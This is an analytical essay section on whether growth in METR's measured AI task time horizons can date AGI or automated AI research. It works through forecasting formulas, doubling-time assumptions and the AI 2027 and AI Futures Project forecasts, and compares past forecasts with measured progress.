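A company could remove the effect of changes in what its researchers delegate by choosing tasks at random from everything they plan to do. With 400 such tasks from each period, the success rate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The company would also need to give some of the same tasks to each new model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of a related method. Researchers all had the same job, making a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either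 Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that took the others eight. Nobody could choose an easier task for the better model, so the difference is much easier to attribute to the models. However, the trial measured people working with AI, and comparing growth on real tasks with growth on METR's chart would require a version in which the agents worked alone.

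## Whether growth in task length can date the arrival of AGI

If the length of the longest task that AI can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, it will eventually match the length of any task people do. Some forecasters date the arrival of AGI by extending METR's trend line to the task length at which they think a system would be an AGI or could take over AI research.

### The numbers behind a date

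The calculation needs a current time horizon h, a doubling time D and a threshold H, which is the task length that stands for AGI. It should also include a correction g for the gap between tests and work. If horizons on real work are a tenth as long as on tests, g is 10. The wait is then

D × log₂(gH/h)

Doubling the target task length or halving the current one adds one doubling time to the estimated wait for AGI, so moderate errors in either length matter fairly little. An error in the doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait.

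A runtime record can't be used as h. The announced records rose from seven hours to thirty in four months of 2025, doubling every 1.9 months. At that rate, the record would reach a year in January 2027, but any company could have fulfilled that prediction by leaving an agent running to monitor a server. There is also no sensible runtime to use as H. A more capable system often finishes the same job sooner, so an AGI might have shorter runs than the agents of 2026.

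The horizon of up to 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is a better starting point. A work month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, public models would reach a work month in about 9.5 months, around September 2027. A work year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings from the same starting point and would take about 22 months.

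These dates are for 50% success on checkable tasks. On METR's original tasks, horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, which would add seven to nine months. Starting from real work would push the dates much later, because agents inside OpenAI had an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes in Naam's comparison.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait for a work month | Wait for a work year |
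|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (tests, 50% success) | 3.6 months | 9.5 months (2027) | 22 months (2028) |
| 27 hours (tests, 50% success) | 7 months | 18 months (2028) | 43 months (2030) |
| 12 minutes (real work, 80% success) | 3.6 months | 35 months (2029) | 48 months (2030) |
| 12 minutes (real work, 80% success) | 7 months | 68 months (2032) | 93 months (2034) |

Starting from 12 minutes adds about seven doublings, which delays every date by two years at the faster pace and four at the slower one. Part of that delay comes from requiring 80% success instead of 50%.

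The lower half of the table assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on tests. OpenAI's success rates implied an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of nearly two years. At that rate, the horizon would take 18 years to reach a work month. This estimate is much too rough to use as a forecast, but it shows that the growth rate on real work, which nobody has measured well, affects the date more than the current horizon does.

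### Forecasts that used task length

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. A commenter in the discussion started by tdo pointed out that a faster-than-exponential line on the scenario's graph put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025. Naam's ratios imply that the scenario's 80% horizon for autumn 2026 was about 22 hours, three to five times as long as METR's results suggest. At the current doubling time, the scenario is therefore six to eight months ahead of actual progress.

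According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* revises such an extrapolation using new data. It forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

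Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5, partly because METR's revised task suite showed faster growth. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple formula, the change from 5.5 months to 4 shortens any wait by 27%, and cutting the threshold to a third removes about six more months. METR's data supported the shorter doubling time, but the lower threshold was a judgment about what a horizon means, which no measurement of horizons could have settled.

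By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had found better ways to set the threshold, since it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these estimates, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

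This calculation has the same form as the one for time horizons, but its threshold is easier to justify because if AI can replace every engineer, it must be speeding up their work enormously. However, uplift is hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a trial that became unreliable because some developers stayed out of it or held back work they expected AI to speed up.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simple models extended trends in research judgment, in the speedup that staff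 reported and in the share of research tasks that AI handled, and none of the models started from a time horizon.

The largest influence on the new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

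Thomas Kwa of METR left time horizons out of his forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. It starts from effective compute, the computing power used for AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency initially fivefold, so effective compute initially grows about thirteenfold a year.

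In this model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, or 7 to 20 months at the initial pace. Repeating that increase brings the share to 88%, then 95%, then 98%, so reaching 99% takes roughly three to seven and a half years from the halfway point. The full model also includes faster research due to automation and slower growth in computing power after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa put little weight on the exact year because most of the inputs were educated guesses.

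### Faster than exponential growth

Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, even infinitely many doublings take only 36 months:

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36

If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AI systems would reach every task length, however long, before the end of 2029. They would reach tasks of a work year in 17 months starting from 27 hours, or 27 months starting from 12 minutes, compared with 22 and 48 months if the doubling time stayed constant. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the wait from 12 minutes would be 92 months. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every measurement made so far and still disagree on whether the same milestone arrives in 2029 or 2034. Kwa found that changing the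 parameter for this effect in the AI Futures Project's model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

An infinite horizon may be plausible, because a person who can run a project for six months can usually run one for three years with much the same skills. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, made this argument in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He thought that for people, the point after which longer tasks require few new skills comes at around a few months, since tasks of that length require skills that tasks of a day or a week do not. On this view, the length of tasks AI can do could grow at an ordinary pace up to about a month and then very quickly.

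Another reason, from Cotra, is that longer tasks are easier to divide among workers. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month of software work fairly well, and people nearly always split up projects that take years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could therefore plan a large project while others carried out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

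AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the most direct evidence of this, but it concerns the overall pace of progress, which METR did not measure in time horizons. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on including the company's internal models.

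The growth of time horizons looks more like one change of pace than a steady acceleration. Greenblatt estimated doubling times of 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, but thought that a single jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain the 2025 figure. METR's latest estimate of about 110 days matches the pace since 2024 on its original suite. Other benchmarks also show a change in 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin describes progress on Epoch's index as roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

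In early 2026, one analysis of METR's revised data estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow. It attributed the faster growth to companies using a rapidly rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, an increase they could not sustain for long. If the pace held through 2027, models would have horizons of around six months by early 2028. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but they put the horizon at 27 hours, and the same pace from there would bring it to only a little over two work months by early 2028.

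The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Fithian found that a tenfold rise in human time is a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others, so a steady gain in ability can produce a trend in hours that bends up or down. It is still possible to measure when the horizon passes 167 hours, but the case for expecting a straight line until then is weaker.

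### What length of task would mean AGI

Greenblatt used an 80% horizon of one month as a threshold, and thought that AI research might start to speed up substantially at about that point. With a doubling time of 170 days, the horizon would take four years to grow from GPT-5's 25 minutes to one month. Greenblatt did not treat the threshold as AGI. Full automation of research engineering would take perhaps another two years, and full automation of AI research 3 to 18 months more, which puts the latter between late 2031 and early 2033. At least a third of the total time therefore comes after the point at which Greenblatt expected time horizons to stop being meaningful.

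The threshold may have been too high even for its original purpose. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research considerably in October 2026, when public models had 80% horizons of roughly four and a half to seven hours. A month of work is 24 to 37 times longer. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than its public ones, but they would need to be about a year and a half ahead to have month-long horizons. More likely, AI can speed up research without doing month-long tasks alone, because people divide the work and check the pieces.

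OpenAI has also tied its goals to task length. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside the company completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, they would complete about 11% of three-day tasks. This estimate is compatible with OpenAI's announcement, because an agent that can do some three-day tasks with direction may still fail most of them alone. "Tasks of a few days" is therefore a usable threshold only if it specifies a success rate, a kind of task and how much human help is allowed.

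Under the formula, the 50% horizon on tests would be about 590 hours, or three and a half work months, by OpenAI's target date of March 2028. The 80% horizon on work inside OpenAI would be about 4.4 hours. The second figure describes an assistant that can be trusted with half a day's work, though someone who read only the first might expect a company without human researchers.

Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. A one-hour programming task usually comes with a set goal, while someone who works on a problem for a year has to decide repeatedly what is worth doing. Agents are weaker at this kind of judgment, as METR's November tests showed. Wiblin adds that software engineering is only part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of the time of staff at AI companies. Progress on messy tasks that last for months could lag behind progress on software by many years, in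 which case a chart of software tasks would be of little use for dating full automation.

Timing people who already know the code, instead of newcomers, would delay the dates by about a year at the current pace. That is small compared with the disagreement over how hard the remaining work is. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. If task length started at METR's 27 hours and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double more than forty times by then and reach billions of years. Erdil's estimate only makes sense if the trend slows a great deal or if full automation depends on things that task length doesn't measure.

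### How the forecasts have done

In January 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. Cotra forecast that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast than to the correction. However, METR used new, harder tasks, while Cotra was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite, which could no longer measure the best models. On the old kind of task, the horizon might well be over 100 hours. The forecast was precise enough to test, but the tasks changed before anyone could check it.

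Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in the first eight months of 2025, despite much more reinforcement learning and several very large training runs, and therefore cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. If task lengths had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5, the 50% horizon would have reached about 15 hours by late November 2026, compared with METR's 27. The 80% horizon would have reached three hours in December 2026, but it did so in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Greenblatt's description of 2025 was reasonable, but the forecast that progress would continue steadily at that pace was too slow. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

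Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated the pace of progress. Most participants in one forecasting panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so about eight months earlier. Todd's own forecast was six hours, which seemed on track in October. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

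Company leaders had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. The scenario in *AI 2027* was more accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its speed. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

This record supports extending trends. Todd's early forecasts were too slow mainly because they assumed growth would fall partway back to its pre-2024 pace. But a correct forecast of METR's curve confirms only the values of h and D. It provides no evidence about H, the task length that would amount to AGI, and very little about the gap between tests and work, so a forecaster who had predicted every horizon since 2019 exactly could still be wrong about the date of AGI by ten years.

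Todd also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal, and AI has had no large effect so far on employment or GDP. Horizons have grown many times longer without the changes people associate with AGI. That could mean the threshold is far away, or that businesses are slow to use what AI can already do. Forecasters could start to tell these explanations apart by writing down now what a model with a 167-hour horizon should be able to do in an ordinary company. If the faster trend holds, they could check those predictions in the autumn of 2027.
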